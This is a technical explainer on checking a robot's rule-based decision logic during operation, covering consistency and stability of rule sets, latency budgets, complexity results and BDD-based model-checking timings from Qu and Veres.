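# Checking a robot's decision logic while it runs: speed, model size and safety

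## What is checked, and how much time there is

A robot's decision logic is the procedure it uses to choose an action based on the information it has. This may be a set of rules that engineers wrote, a method for picking from a library of plans, or a policy learned from data. Decision logic can fail even when each part of it looks sensible, because two rules may require opposite actions, or a wrong sensor reading may cause a good rule to give a wrong result. Engineers look for such faults before they deploy a robot, often with formal verification, a family of methods that prove statements about a model of the program, whereas ordinary testing only samples the program's behaviour. A robot can also run some of these checks itself during operation, before each action. Each check then has a deadline, the latest moment at which its result can still change the action.

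### The reasoning cycle

Much of the research concerns robots with explicit rules, and many of those follow the belief-desire-intention model. The robot's program stores beliefs (statements about the world that it treats as true or false), desires (things it might pursue) and intentions (plans it has committed to), and works through them in a loop called the reasoning cycle. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, lay out the cycle of Jason, a well-known programming language for such robots:

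1. The program updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, and records each change as an event.
2. It selects one event to deal with.
3. It collects the plans that this event triggers, keeps those whose context (a condition on the current beliefs) holds, and picks one.
4. It adds that plan to its intentions and selects one intention to advance.
5. It executes the next action of that intention.

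Izzo and colleagues propose a simpler design, the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA). It runs in parallel every triggered plan whose context holds, so it does not need to select a single event or intention. LISA also applies the robot's logical rules in every cycle until the conclusions stop changing.

A check can sit at several points in this loop. Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, put one right after sensing, where the program tests doubtful readings against rules of simple physics, and another just before acting. For the check before acting, the program simulates what would follow each candidate action over some period, adds the predicted events to its beliefs and tests the result against the robot's rules of behaviour. Only actions that pass go on to the final choice. Izzo and colleagues suggest a check at plan selection that estimates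 each applicable plan's probability of completing the mission.

Checking can also continue while a plan runs. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that checks a plan's preconditions and whether the processor can complete the plan's tasks before they are due, then keeps checking during each action that the conditions it depends on still hold. The established belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks let a programmer schedule a task for a given time, but time plays no part in their decisions, so an overloaded program can decide too late for the answer to matter. Traldi and colleagues built their cycle to address this, and they attach a deadline and a priority to every goal. They validated it in a video game.

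### What a check looks for

Qu and Veres work with rules of the form "if this condition holds, set that variable to true (or false)". At any moment every variable is true, false or unknown, and a valuation assigns one of these values to every variable. In each round, all the rules whose conditions hold fire at once and produce the next valuation. The rule set is consistent if this process never forces a variable to take opposite values.

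A clash can stay hidden for a round or more. For example, suppose the rules are "if *a*, then *c* and not *b*" and "if not *b*, then not *c*", and that *a* starts out true while *b* and *c* are unknown. The first round makes *b* false and *c* true. In the second round, the first rule sets *c* to true again, but the second rule sets it to false.

A rule set is stable if applying its rules repeatedly leads to a valuation that no longer changes. An unstable rule set cycles and never reaches a conclusion, so at least one variable must flip and flip back. Qu and Veres prove that every unstable rule set is therefore also inconsistent under a strict definition of consistency, which forbids any settled variable to reverse. They then relax the definition, because a starting belief may be wrong and a rule that corrects it is useful. Under the relaxed definition, a contradiction arises only when two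 rules set the same variable to opposite values at the same moment, so stability must be checked separately.

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for example that the arm never moves while a person is within reach. It is about what the robot does, whereas consistency is only about whether the rules agree with one another and with the robot's beliefs.

Model checking can test all of these. It works on a transition system, which is a model made of states and the permitted steps between them; for a rule set, each valuation is a state and each round of rule application is a step. A program called a model checker searches the states that the model can reach from its start, looking for a run that breaks the stated property. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample. Engineers state the property in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time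 to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". One of them, ◇, means "at some moment". Qu and Veres write consistency, in the relaxed sense, as

¬◇(C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₘ)

where each C describes one possible clash: two rules that set the same variable to opposite values both have their conditions met. In words, no run ever reaches a clash. (They also give algorithms that find clashes without evaluating the whole formula.) Put descriptions of physical danger in place of the clashes and the same formula expresses a safety property.

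### A glass or a light effect

Qu and Veres illustrate this with a household robot that has arms and sees something roll across a table. It may be a glass, or it may be only a light effect. In the paper the goals and the rules use different names for the same variables (*proper_action* in one place, *wrong_in_action* in another). With one name for each, the rules come to this:

- If an object rolls and the robot does not stop it, it falls. If the robot stops it, it does not fall.
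- An object that falls breaks, and a broken object is useless. An object that does not fall does not break and is not useless.
- If the object is useless, *proper_action* is false.
- To stop an object is to handle it. To do nothing is not to stop it.
- If the robot handles something that is a light effect, *proper_sensing* is false.

The goals are that the object is not useless and that *proper_action* and *proper_sensing* are both true.

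If the robot believes only that an object is rolling, it can stop the glass, and if it believes only that this is a light effect, it can ignore the light. If it believes both, neither stopping the object nor doing nothing meets the goal. If it does nothing, the object falls, breaks and becomes useless, which makes *proper_action* false after five rounds of rule application. If it stops the object, it is handling something that it also believes to be a light effect, which makes *proper_sensing* false after two rounds.

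So the robot must sense again. Qu and Veres add two rules for this. If the further readings do not confirm that an object is rolling, that belief becomes false, and the same applies to the belief that there is a light effect. Unless the new readings confirm both beliefs, at least one action becomes acceptable. If they do confirm both, the robot still has no acceptable action and has less time left. The paper does not say so explicitly, but the example seems to require that a goal that turns false counts as a contradiction, while a belief that turns false after further sensing counts as a correction.

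The same scene can show instability if we add the rules "if the object is useless, stop it" and "if it is not useless, do not stop it", and the robot believes only that an object is rolling. The reasoning then never settles, because stopping the glass keeps it whole, a whole glass should not be stopped, a glass that is not stopped falls and breaks, and a broken glass is useless and so should be stopped.

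A consistency check can pass an unsafe decision if the rules are incomplete. For example, if the rule that a falling object breaks is missing, doing nothing as a glass falls contradicts no rule, so the check passes even though the glass breaks.

The household robot is a hypothetical example, and a very small one. Qu and Veres timed their algorithms on artificial rule sets and report no trial on a physical machine. Where safety is at stake, they require the robot to reject an action if it would break a rule under any combination of the undecided readings. The number of cases to check rises from eight with two undecided readings and two actions to 5,120 with ten undecided readings and five actions.

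### How large is a model?

The time a check takes depends on the size of the model, which people measure in several ways. Rules and variables are the easiest to count. The number of possible states grows much faster, because each two-valued variable doubles it and each variable that can also be unknown triples it, though only some of those states are reachable.

The largest test model of Qu and Veres has 352 variables, of which 31 can be unknown. That allows about 10¹¹¹ valuations, and the model can reach about 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ of them. No computer could list that many, so the model checker stores sets of valuations as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph in which each node tests one two-valued variable. A three-valued variable needs two BDD variables, so the model has 383 in total. Memory use and running time, however, depend on the number of nodes in the graph, which the paper does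 not report and which nobody can work out from the other figures. The same set of valuations can need a small graph or an enormous one, depending on the order in which the graph tests the variables.

Checks that predict the outcome of a plan also have a look-ahead, which is how many steps into the future the model extends. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, ran a model checker on a small wheeled robot with a model that always had 15 states. Generating a two-step plan took 6.6 milliseconds on average and a four-step plan took 11.49, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to speed. Chandler and colleagues attributed the increase mainly to sorting more of the readings from the robot's lidar, a laser range scanner, before the search began.

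### The time budget

Latency is the time from a sensor reading to a usable verdict, including the time to build the model, which can take much longer than the check itself. Chandler and colleagues describe an earlier system that connected SPIN, a standard model checker, to a simulated car in traffic. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages took about 3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, a robot covers 2 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 3 metres in 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues set a deadline of 100 milliseconds for their own robot, which is 10 centimetres of travel at that speed.

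Sensing also takes time. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), a study of the software in driverless cars, calculates reaction time by adding the wait for the next sensor frame, the computation in each module, and the time data spends waiting while the computer finishes earlier work. It notes that the usual "end-to-end" figures leave out the wait for the sensor. That wait can be the longest of these. The lidar on Chandler and colleagues' robot delivers about five scans a second, so up to 200 milliseconds may pass before an obstacle appears in a scan, which is twice the deadline for the processing that follows.

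The robot still needs time to act after the check finishes. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) assumes 10 milliseconds for detection and 5 for the control loop of a small drone, and requires the alarm to come early enough to leave time for both steps and the evasive manoeuvre. Sensing, model building, checking and acting must all fit within the available time. For a ground robot, the stopping distance must also be added to the distances above.

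If a check can't be made faster, the robot can move more slowly to allow time for it. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a robot relies on a vision-language model that takes about 3 seconds to interpret camera images. The robot's top speed is 0.35 metres per second. At that speed, with an obstacle 4 metres ahead, the model can complete three answers before the robot reaches it. At 1 metre per second, the model could complete only one.

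The time budget for the same machine also varies with the situation. Liu and colleagues delayed a car's control commands by increasing amounts in several test scenarios until it crashed. When the car ahead braked 10 metres away, the tolerable latency was 622 milliseconds at 20 kilometres per hour and 411 milliseconds at 35. In an "occluded cut-in", where the car cannot detect the hazard until it comes out from behind something, the tolerable latency was 160 milliseconds at 25 kilometres per hour and a distance of 3.9 metres.

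Checks before deployment can run overnight, but they have to cover every situation that the designers foresee, which is why Izzo and colleagues include models of the environment and the human operator. A check during operation can start from the robot's current beliefs, which narrows the search, but it has to finish in time on every run. A developer uses a counterexample found before deployment to fix the rules, while the robot uses one found during operation to decide what to sense again or which action to drop.

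A check that runs during operation can be fast on average and still miss a critical deadline, so mean latency is not a reliable measure. Liu and colleagues cite figures from commercial driverless cars travelling at 5.6 metres per second. With the average latency of 164 milliseconds, a car can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away, but in a slow case of 740 milliseconds the obstacle has to be 8.3 metres away. In their own measurements of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the mean latency was 73.73 milliseconds and the worst case was 203.16. Latency rose with traffic density, so the slow cases tend to occur when the car has the most to avoid.

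Even a measured worst case is only the slowest run observed. The longest time Chandler and colleagues recorded for a four-step plan was 21.62 milliseconds, far inside their deadline, but it comes from only 18 such plans. They argue that the work any one plan can require is limited, because the number of laser readings per scan and the number of states are both fixed. A guarantee would need a proven maximum in milliseconds, which they do not derive from that limit.

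## What complexity theory says about larger models

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, usually for the hardest input of each size. For a consistency check, the input is the rule set and the robot's current beliefs. A small change in the definition of consistency can turn a check that needs only a few passes through the rules into one that can need more passes than any robot has time for.

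### Checking a single valuation

Under the strict definition, no variable may reverse once it has a value. To check one starting valuation in which *u* variables are unknown, a program works in rounds. In each round, it tests the conditions of all the rules and applies the rules whose conditions hold. If two of them set one variable to opposite values, or if a rule reverses a variable that already has a value, the rule set is inconsistent and the check ends. The check also ends if nothing changes, because every later round would be the same. Otherwise, at least one unknown variable has received a value, which it must keep. That can happen at most *u* times, so the check takes at most *u* + 1 rounds.

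If *u* variables start unknown and the rules contain *L* conditions in all, the program tests at most (*u* + 1) × *L* conditions. The household robot's ten rules contain 13 conditions, and at most five of its variables start unknown, so the limit is 78 tests. Qu and Veres's largest test model has 31 unknown variables, so one valuation needs at most 32 rounds. The program follows a single run and never searches the model's other valuations.

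Work of this kind takes polynomial time, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. An engineer who knows the longest time that one condition can take can also multiply it by the limit to get a proven maximum in milliseconds. Chandler and colleagues did not have such a maximum for their robot.

### Undecided readings

With *k* undecided sensor readings, each either true or false, a safety-critical action must pass in all 2ᵏ cases. If checking one case takes 10 microseconds (an assumed figure), ten undecided readings take about 10 milliseconds and 20 take about 10 seconds. A deadline of 100 milliseconds is long enough to check one candidate action with up to 13 undecided readings. A processor a thousand times faster would allow only ten more.

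A better algorithm might skip most of the cases, but probably no algorithm can do so for every rule set, because the problem is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can verify in polynomial time. Here the evidence is one combination of readings under which the rules contradict each other, and a program can verify it by checking the rules against that combination alone. A problem in coNP is coNP-complete if a program can translate every other problem in coNP into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

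The proof of completeness needs only two rules. Take any logical formula *F* over the undecided readings, add a variable *b* that starts unknown, and write

*F* → *b*
*F* → ¬*b*

If some combination of readings makes *F* true, both rules fire and *b* receives opposite values. If no combination does, neither rule ever fires. So the rules are consistent in every case exactly when *F* can never be true. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula can never be true is a standard coNP-complete problem, and the consistency check is therefore at least as hard. (Qu and Veres assume that at least one rule fires in every valuation. An extra rule that always fires and sets some unrelated variable to true satisfies this without affecting the proof.)

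### When beliefs may be revised

The limit of *u* + 1 rounds depends on variables keeping their values once settled. The relaxed definition drops this requirement so that the robot can correct a wrong belief. One example in Qu and Veres has four variables, three of them unknown at the start, so a strict check would end within four rounds. Under the relaxed definition, the run takes six rounds to settle, during which one variable becomes true, then false, then true again.

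A run can also become exponentially long. For example, some variables can represent the digits of a binary number, with two rules for each digit. When all the lower digits are 1, one rule changes the digit from 0 to 1 and the other changes it from 1 to 0, so each round adds one to the number. Two more rules contradict each other when every digit is 1. With 30 digits, this makes 62 rules, and a run starting from zero takes more than a billion rounds to reach the contradiction, or about 18 minutes at 1 microsecond a round. A check that stopped after a million rounds would miss it.

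A person can predict where this counter will end, and a program might too, but probably no fast method works for all rule sets, because the general problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it also includes harder problems. A consistency check is in PSPACE because the program only has to store the current valuation and a count of the rounds. Once the count exceeds the number of possible valuations, the run must be repeating itself, so the program can stop.

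The proof that the check is as hard as anything in PSPACE comes from the study of Boolean networks, which biologists use to model genes and signals that switch one another on and off. Each variable has a formula for its next value, and in synchronous networks all variables update at once. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (2018) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a network ever gets from one given configuration to another. For synchronous networks, the proof relies on an earlier result about reaction systems, an abstract model of chemistry. *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) explains that reaction systems are Boolean networks in which a substance is present at the next step if, for at least one reaction that produces it, every ingredient is present and every inhibitor is absent. These formulas are much like a robot's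 rules.

A robot's rules can encode such a network. Each variable *x* with formula *f* becomes two rules, *f* → *x* and ¬*f* → ¬*x*. Their conditions never hold together, so these rules reproduce the network without a clash. If we again add *F* → *b* and *F* → ¬*b*, where *F* now describes the target configuration, the rules clash exactly when the network reaches the target. The relaxed check is therefore PSPACE-hard even if the robot has no undecided readings.

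Stability is no easier to establish. The 2018 paper also proves that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a network has a configuration that its formulas leave unchanged. If such a configuration exists, the robot's reasoning may still never reach it.

Firing one rule at a time doesn't reduce the complexity of checking. Chatain, Haar and colleagues show in *Concurrency in Boolean networks* (2019) that reachability is also PSPACE-complete when only one variable updates at each step. Qu and Veres note that two rules then never fire together, so every rule set passes the relaxed consistency check, but a rule set that was stable may start to cycle. Their four-variable example can loop forever if the program keeps passing over the one rule that would end the loop.

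A looser model can take less computation to check. *Synthesis of Boolean Networks from Biological Dynamical Constraints using Answer-Set Programming* (2019) uses a "most permissive" way of updating a network, which can reach every configuration that the usual ways can reach, and sometimes others. Deciding whether one configuration can reach another is then NP-complete, but takes only polynomial time if no variable switches another on in some configurations and off in others. The counter fails this condition because its lower digits do this to higher ones. If a robot's rules cannot clash in the looser model, they cannot clash in the original, but a clash in the looser model may be a false alarm.

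### Consistency and satisfiability

Logicians usually test a set of rules for satisfiability, which means that some assignment of true and false to all the variables obeys every rule. Qu and Veres pose their problem in this form, asking whether the unknown variables can take values that satisfy all the rules. Their algorithms, however, apply the rules and look for clashes, and this can give a different answer. Consider four rules:

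*b* → *c*
*b* → ¬*c*
¬*b* → *c*
¬*b* → ¬*c*

Whether *b* is true or false, the rules require *c* to be both true and false, so no assignment satisfies all four. But while *b* is unknown, no rule's condition holds, so none fires. The run settles immediately, and the rule set counts as consistent.

Under the strict definition, every value that the rules produce follows logically from the starting beliefs, so any contradiction that the check finds is real. The check can still miss contradictions, so a pass doesn't prove that all the rules can hold together.

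If *b* is an undecided sensor reading, testing every combination of readings exposes the problem, because a clash appears when the program tries *b* as true. The gap remains for variables the robot can only infer. The program could try both values for those too, but 31 unknown variables give about two billion cases, which would take about six hours at 10 microseconds each.

This example can be solved much faster because each rule links only two variables. Garg's *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* covers a method for such rules that draws an arrow from each statement to whatever it forces. Every rule can also be read backwards, so *b* → ¬*c* also means that *c* forces ¬*b*. Here *b* forces *c*, which forces ¬*b*, and ¬*b* forces *c*, which forces *b*. Since *b* can be neither true nor false, the rules are unsatisfiable. The method takes time proportional to the number of rules.

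### Horn rules

Rules with several conditions are harder to check in general, but Horn rules are an exception. A Horn rule has only positive conditions. When certain variables are all true, it either requires another variable to be true or forbids the combination. A program can check a set of Horn rules by forward chaining, which Garg also covers. It starts from the variables known to be true and keeps adding whatever follows. If it never completes a forbidden combination or makes a variable true that is known to be false, it can set all the other variables to false, and every rule holds. Forward chaining therefore finds any contradiction in a set of Horn rules, which makes it a full test of satisfiability. The best algorithms take time proportional to the total length of the rules, without a separate pass over them for each round of additions.

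With Horn rules, the program also has to test far fewer cases. If two assignments obey a set of Horn rules, so does the combined assignment in which a variable is true only if it is true in both. This is because when a rule's conditions hold in the combined assignment, they hold in both originals, so the conclusion holds in both and therefore in the combination. The program therefore only needs to test the case in which all *k* undecided readings are true and the *k* cases in which exactly one is false. If each of these has a valid assignment, combining those assignments gives a valid one for every other combination of readings. With 20 undecided readings, the program tests 21 cases instead of 1,048,576.

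The restriction to positive conditions is less severe than it looks, since nine of the household robot's ten rules are already logically equivalent to Horn rules. For example, "an object that does not fall does not break" means the same as "a broken object has fallen". The exception is the rule that a rolling object falls if the robot does not stop it. All ten become Horn rules if the designer replaces the variable "the robot stops the object" with "the robot lets the object go", and "the robot handles the object" with "the robot keeps its hands off". This requires the rule about light effects to set *proper_sensing* to false. Qu and Veres have it set *wrong_in_sensing* to true, so the designer would have to reverse that variable as well. Such replacements don't always work. For instance, none of them turns the four rules about *b* and *c* into Horn rules. The computational savings also depend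 on variables keeping their values, so they don't carry over to a robot that revises its beliefs partway through a run.

### The cost of model checking

The time model checking takes depends partly on the logic in which engineers write the property. The branching-time logic CTL (computation tree logic) can describe the different futures open at each state, as in "some path from here leads to a clash". The linear-time logic LTL (linear temporal logic) describes one run at a time. The time to check a CTL property is proportional to the size of the transition system multiplied by the length of the property. For LTL, the time is also proportional to the size of the system, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the property. In *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) cite as well known the result that LTL model checking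 is PSPACE-complete.

The choice of logic matters most for long properties. Qu and Veres write stability as a formula with a separate part for each value that each variable might settle on. For their largest test model, the formula has 735 parts, and a CTL model checker has to search the states repeatedly for each one. They show that a single search is enough for a consistent rule set. The program finds the states that lead only to themselves, works backwards to every state that can reach them, and checks whether these include every starting state.

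When the safety property is short, the size of the transition system affects checking time far more than the choice of logic does. Checking time grows in proportion to that size, and ten more two-valued variables multiply the number of possible states by 1,024. CTL model checking, too, is PSPACE-complete when its complexity is measured against the length of the rules instead of the number of states.

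### The order of variables in a BDD

For a model checker that uses binary decision diagrams, the size of the graphs matters more than the number of states. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, introduced the kind of BDD in which every path tests the variables in the same order, and he gave an example of how much that order matters. Applied to a robot, it could go as follows. A workspace has *n* zones, and the arm must not move in any zone where there is a person. For each zone *i*, let *pᵢ* mean that a person is in it and *mᵢ* that the arm is moving in it. The situation is dangerous if

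(*p₁* ∧ *m₁*) ∨ (*p₂* ∧ *m₂*) ∨ … ∨ (*pₙ* ∧ *mₙ*)

For *n* zones, the graph has 2*n* + 2 nodes if it tests the variables zone by zone, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it tests all the *p* variables before any of the *m* variables. That is 8 or 16 nodes for three zones, and 42 or 2,097,152 for 20 zones.

Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the variables one at a time and gives the answer at the end. In the zone-by-zone order, it only needs to store whether it has found danger and whether there is a person in the current zone. In the other order, it has to store which of the *n* zones are occupied before it reads anything about the arm. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of occupied zones, and the graph needs a separate branch for each.

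Finding the best order is coNP-complete, though Bryant found that someone who understands the application can usually choose a good one. For some functions, such as multiplying two binary numbers, the graphs grow exponentially in every order. Bryant found that some multiplication graphs exceeded 100,000 nodes once the numbers were longer than ten bits. A robot's rules could have this problem if they multiply a speed by a time to predict a distance.

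The time to combine two BDDs is at most roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. Bryant considered this a major advantage over earlier programs, which would run at a reasonable pace and then suddenly "blow up". But this limit applies to each operation separately, and a search for reachable states performs many in a row. Each result can be larger than the graphs it was built from, so the set of reachable states can need an exponentially large graph even when the graph for the rules is small.

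The size of the graph for the rules depends heavily on their structure. If the parts of a system form a chain or a tree, and each part stores only a limited amount about the others, the graph grows in proportion to the number of parts. Qu and Veres built their test models from chains in which each variable sets the next, which suits BDDs, so their timings are weak evidence about rule sets with a more complex structure.

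### Applying the results to one robot

A hardness result, such as a proof that the general problem is coNP-complete, applies to a whole family of rule sets as they grow. It doesn't show that a particular robot's rule set is hard to check, and the household robot's is easy. Engineers also can't use such a proof to calculate how many milliseconds a check will take. They have to time the check on the robot's own rules and processor, with the variable order it will use in service.

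The results show that the number of rules is a poor basis for a promise about speed. The counter's 62 rules can run for more than a billion rounds, whereas a chain of 62 rules, each making the next variable true, settles after 62 rounds. A manufacturer that lets customers add rules of any form can't guarantee a deadline just by limiting how many they add. It could guarantee one by also limiting the length of the rules and the number of undecided readings, and by preventing settled variables from reversing.

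If the rule set is fixed, engineers can do the hard part of the computation before deployment by building a BDD of all the valuations from which a clash follows. The robot then looks up its current valuation by following a single path through the graph. This takes at most one test per BDD variable, or 383 tests for the largest model of Qu and Veres. The graph may be too large for the robot's memory, but the engineers will find this out before the robot goes into service.

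## Timing tests of rule-consistency checks

Qu and Veres (2014), in *On efficient consistency checks by robots*, presented two algorithms that a robot could use to check its own rules in real time, one for consistency and one for stability. In 2016 they published an extended version, with the household robot, in a robotics journal. For this version they built both algorithms into MCMAS, an open-source model checker that Qu had helped to write, and timed them on ten artificial rule sets. These rules leave the consistency algorithm almost nothing to do, so its most striking result, a check that took less than a millisecond on a model with about 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ reachable states, is less impressive than it sounds.

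### From rules to a transition system

Both algorithms work on a transition system, so a program first has to translate the rules into one. If *u* variables start unknown and *k* start with a known value, the system has 3ᵘ × 2ᵏ states, one for each valuation. The known variables can start with any combination of values, so a single search starts from 2ᵏ states at once and covers every set of beliefs that the robot might hold about those variables.

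Most states have exactly one successor, because the rules that fire determine the next valuation. If two rules contradict each other by setting a variable to opposite values, the transition system branches and the state has two successors, one for each value. If *j* variables clash in the same round, the state has 2ʲ successors.

Take the two rules from the earlier example of a hidden clash:

*a* → ¬*b* ∧ *c*
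¬*b* → ¬*c*

Only *a* is known at the start, so there are 3² × 2 = 18 states, and two of them are starting states. We write each state as the values of *a*, *b* and *c* in order, with 1 for true, 0 for false and ? for unknown. In 0??, no rule fires, so the state leads back to itself. In 1??, the first rule fires and leads to 101. There the first rule sets *c* to true and the second sets it to false, so 101 has two successors, 101 itself and 100. The state 100 has the same two successors, because *a* is still true and *b* still false. The search reaches only four of the 18 states.

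A model checker can look for forks directly if an engineer writes this CTL formula for *c* and adds a similar part for every other variable:

AG ¬(EX(*c* is true) ∧ EX(*c* is false))

EX means "in some next state" and AG means "in every reachable state", so the formula rules out any reachable state with one successor where *c* is true and another where it is false. LTL can't express this, because it describes one run at a time and this condition compares two. Qu and Veres used this CTL formula as the baseline for timing their own consistency algorithm.

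A mistake in the translation can hide a contradiction. Qu and Veres's sample program for this example reverses the second rule, so that a false *c* makes *b* false. No rule in that program sets *b* to true or *c* to false, so a model checker would find it consistent. They note that a compiler could generate these programs automatically, which would make such mistakes less likely.

### The consistency algorithm

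The algorithm checks only for rules that set a variable to opposite values at the same moment, which is the relaxed definition of consistency. It goes through the variables one by one:

1. Collect the conditions of all the rules that set the variable to true, and join them with "or". Do the same for the rules that set it to false.
2. Build a BDD of the valuations that satisfy both of these combined conditions.
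3. If there are none, the rules can't clash over this variable, whatever the robot believes, so go on to the next variable.
4. Otherwise, test whether any of these valuations is a reachable state. If one is, the rule set is inconsistent.

In the example, the rules never set *b* to true, so *b* passes at step 3. For *c*, the two conditions are "*a* is true" and "*b* is false". Both hold in the reachable state 101, so the check fails.

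The algorithm saves work by using one BDD for each variable instead of comparing rules in pairs, which would take 25 comparisons for a variable that five rules set to true and five set to false. It also avoids the usual search for whether some run reaches a clash, in which a model checker starts from the clashes and repeatedly adds the states that lead to them. MCMAS has already generated the reachable states, so it only has to check whether any of them is a clash. It can also run this check while generating the states and stop at the first clash.

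### The stability algorithm

Once a rule set has passed the consistency check, every state has exactly one successor and every starting state has exactly one run. A run that can reach a resting state, meaning a state that leads only to itself, is then bound to reach it. Qu and Veres use this to test stability with a single backward search:

1. Find all the resting states, by keeping only those steps in which the next state equals the current one.
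2. Add every state that has a step into this set, and repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Remove all these states from the set of starting states. If none is left, the rule set is stable.

For instance, their four-variable example has this run when *a* is true:

1??? → 11?1 → 0101 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 0100

The last state is a resting state, and the backward search reaches the starting state from there in six rounds. The other starting state, 0???, is itself a resting state, so the rule set is stable.

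The CTL formula for stability is much more expensive to check, since each of its many parts needs a separate search.

### Recovering the shortest counterexample

A robot can't work out which belief to doubt from a verdict of "inconsistent" alone, so it also needs a counterexample. To find the shortest one, Qu and Veres store the new states from each round of the forward search as a separate layer. Layer 0 contains the starting states, layer 1 the states that the search first reaches after one round, and so on. The program picks a clashing state from the earliest layer that contains one. It then picks any predecessor of that state in the layer before, and continues backwards until it reaches a starting state.

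In the two-rule example, layer 0 contains 0?? and 1??, layer 1 contains 101, and layer 2 contains 100. The first clash is in layer 1, and the counterexample is 1?? → 101.

For an unstable rule set, the program first discards every state that can reach a resting state, then looks for cycles among the rest. If the rule set is consistent, no two cycles share a state, because a shared state would have two successors. A standard graph algorithm can therefore separate the cycles, and the program traces each one back through the layers in the same way.

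Qu and Veres give no timings for using counterexamples to decide what to sense again. A robot that does this would have to add that time to the latency of the check.

### The test models and the results

Qu and Veres built the test models from rings of 32 variables, with no rules linking one ring to another. In each round, every variable in a ring takes the value that the one before it had, except the first, which takes the opposite of the last variable's value. Each model has one ring in which only the first variable is known at the start, plus one to ten rings in which all 32 are known.

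The results for four of the ten models are as follows, with times in seconds:

| Variables | Reachable states | Consistency, CTL formula | Consistency, direct algorithm | Stability, CTL formula | Stability, direct algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.049 | < 0.001 | 1.884 | 0.001 |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.154 | < 0.001 | 38.216 | 0.010 |
| 288 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 0.571 | < 0.001 | 19.169 | 0.066 |
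| 352 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ | 2.242 | < 0.001 | 73.112 | 0.022 |

On the largest model, the direct stability algorithm was about 3,300 times as fast as the formula. Chandler and colleagues chose a deadline of 100 milliseconds for their robot. The direct algorithms would meet that deadline on every model, but the stability formula would take almost two seconds even on the smallest.

Checking stability with the formula took 39 times as long for the largest model as for the smallest. The formula has 159 parts for the smallest model and 735 for the largest, and the average time per part rose from about 12 milliseconds to about 100. The number of reachable states grew by a factor of about 5 × 10⁸⁶, so it had very little to do with the increase in time.

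Time doesn't rise steadily with the number of variables. When the number of variables rose from 256 to 288, the time for both formulas halved, but the time for the direct stability algorithm rose more than sixfold. Qu and Veres don't explain this. One possible cause is the order in which the BDDs test the variables, since BDD software can change that order during a run. Qu and Veres also give a single time for each check, without stating the number of runs or the spread, so some of the variation could be noise. An engineer couldn't use these figures to predict the time for a model with 400 variables.

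### What the timings measure

The large state counts come almost entirely from the starting values. The ring with unknown variables has only 126 reachable states. Each further ring multiplies the total by 2³², because its 32 variables can start with any combination of values, so the largest model has 126 × 2³²⁰ states. All of those combinations are starting states, so the model checker doesn't have to search for them. A BDD also leaves out any variable whose value doesn't affect the result, so the graph of the reachable states needs no nodes for the further rings and is the same size for 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ states as for 5.4 × 10¹¹.

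The consistency check never had to look at these states anyway. In every ring, one rule sets a variable to true if its neighbour is true, and another sets it to false if its neighbour is false. The neighbour can't be both, so every variable passes at step 3 and the algorithm ends before it consults the reachable states. A result of under a millisecond shows that step 3 is fast for simple conditions. It gives no information about step 4, which is where a rule set with a possible clash would need most of the time. (The household robot would get as far as step 4 if its goals became rules that always fire.)

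The stability check was similarly easy. A ring can never come to rest, because all its values would have to be equal while the first was the opposite of the last. With no resting states, every test model is unstable, and the backward search starts from an empty set and ends immediately. A stable rule set with long runs would need many rounds of searching, but Qu and Veres did not time one.

The verdict on all ten models would have been different under the strict definition of consistency, because at least one known variable in each of the further rings reverses in the first round.

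It is also unclear whether the times include generating the reachable states. Qu and Veres describe the column for the direct consistency check as the time spent on building the BDD for each variable, which suggests that the search for reachable states is excluded. This forward search needs 63 rounds on these models, so a total of under a millisecond would leave less than 16 microseconds per round, which also seems too fast for a model with 383 BDD variables. If the figure excludes the search, it isn't the full delay a robot would face. Qu and Veres don't name the processor either, so readers can't scale the figures to a particular robot's computer.

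The first three steps of the consistency check depend only on the rules, so engineers can run them before deployment. If every variable passes, the rule set is consistent under the relaxed definition from any starting beliefs, and the robot doesn't need to repeat the check until the rules change. Engineers could aim for this by giving opposing rules mutually exclusive conditions, as in the rings.

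A robot in operation often has a simpler problem than the one in the tests, because it has one set of beliefs rather than 2³²¹. From any starting valuation, the largest model passes through 95 different valuations before one repeats. A program that just applies the rules would test 704 conditions in each round, or 66,880 in all. At an assumed 10 nanoseconds per test, that takes about 0.7 milliseconds, so a robot with no undecided readings could do without BDDs here.

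BDDs are more useful when some readings are undecided, because a program can treat each undecided reading as a variable that may start either true or false and cover all the combinations in a single search. With ten undecided readings and five candidate actions, simulating all 5,120 cases at 0.7 milliseconds each would take about 3.5 seconds. Five searches at 22 milliseconds each would take 110 milliseconds, plus whatever time the published figure leaves out. This advantage depends on the BDDs staying small, which is unlikely for every rule set because the problem is coNP-complete.

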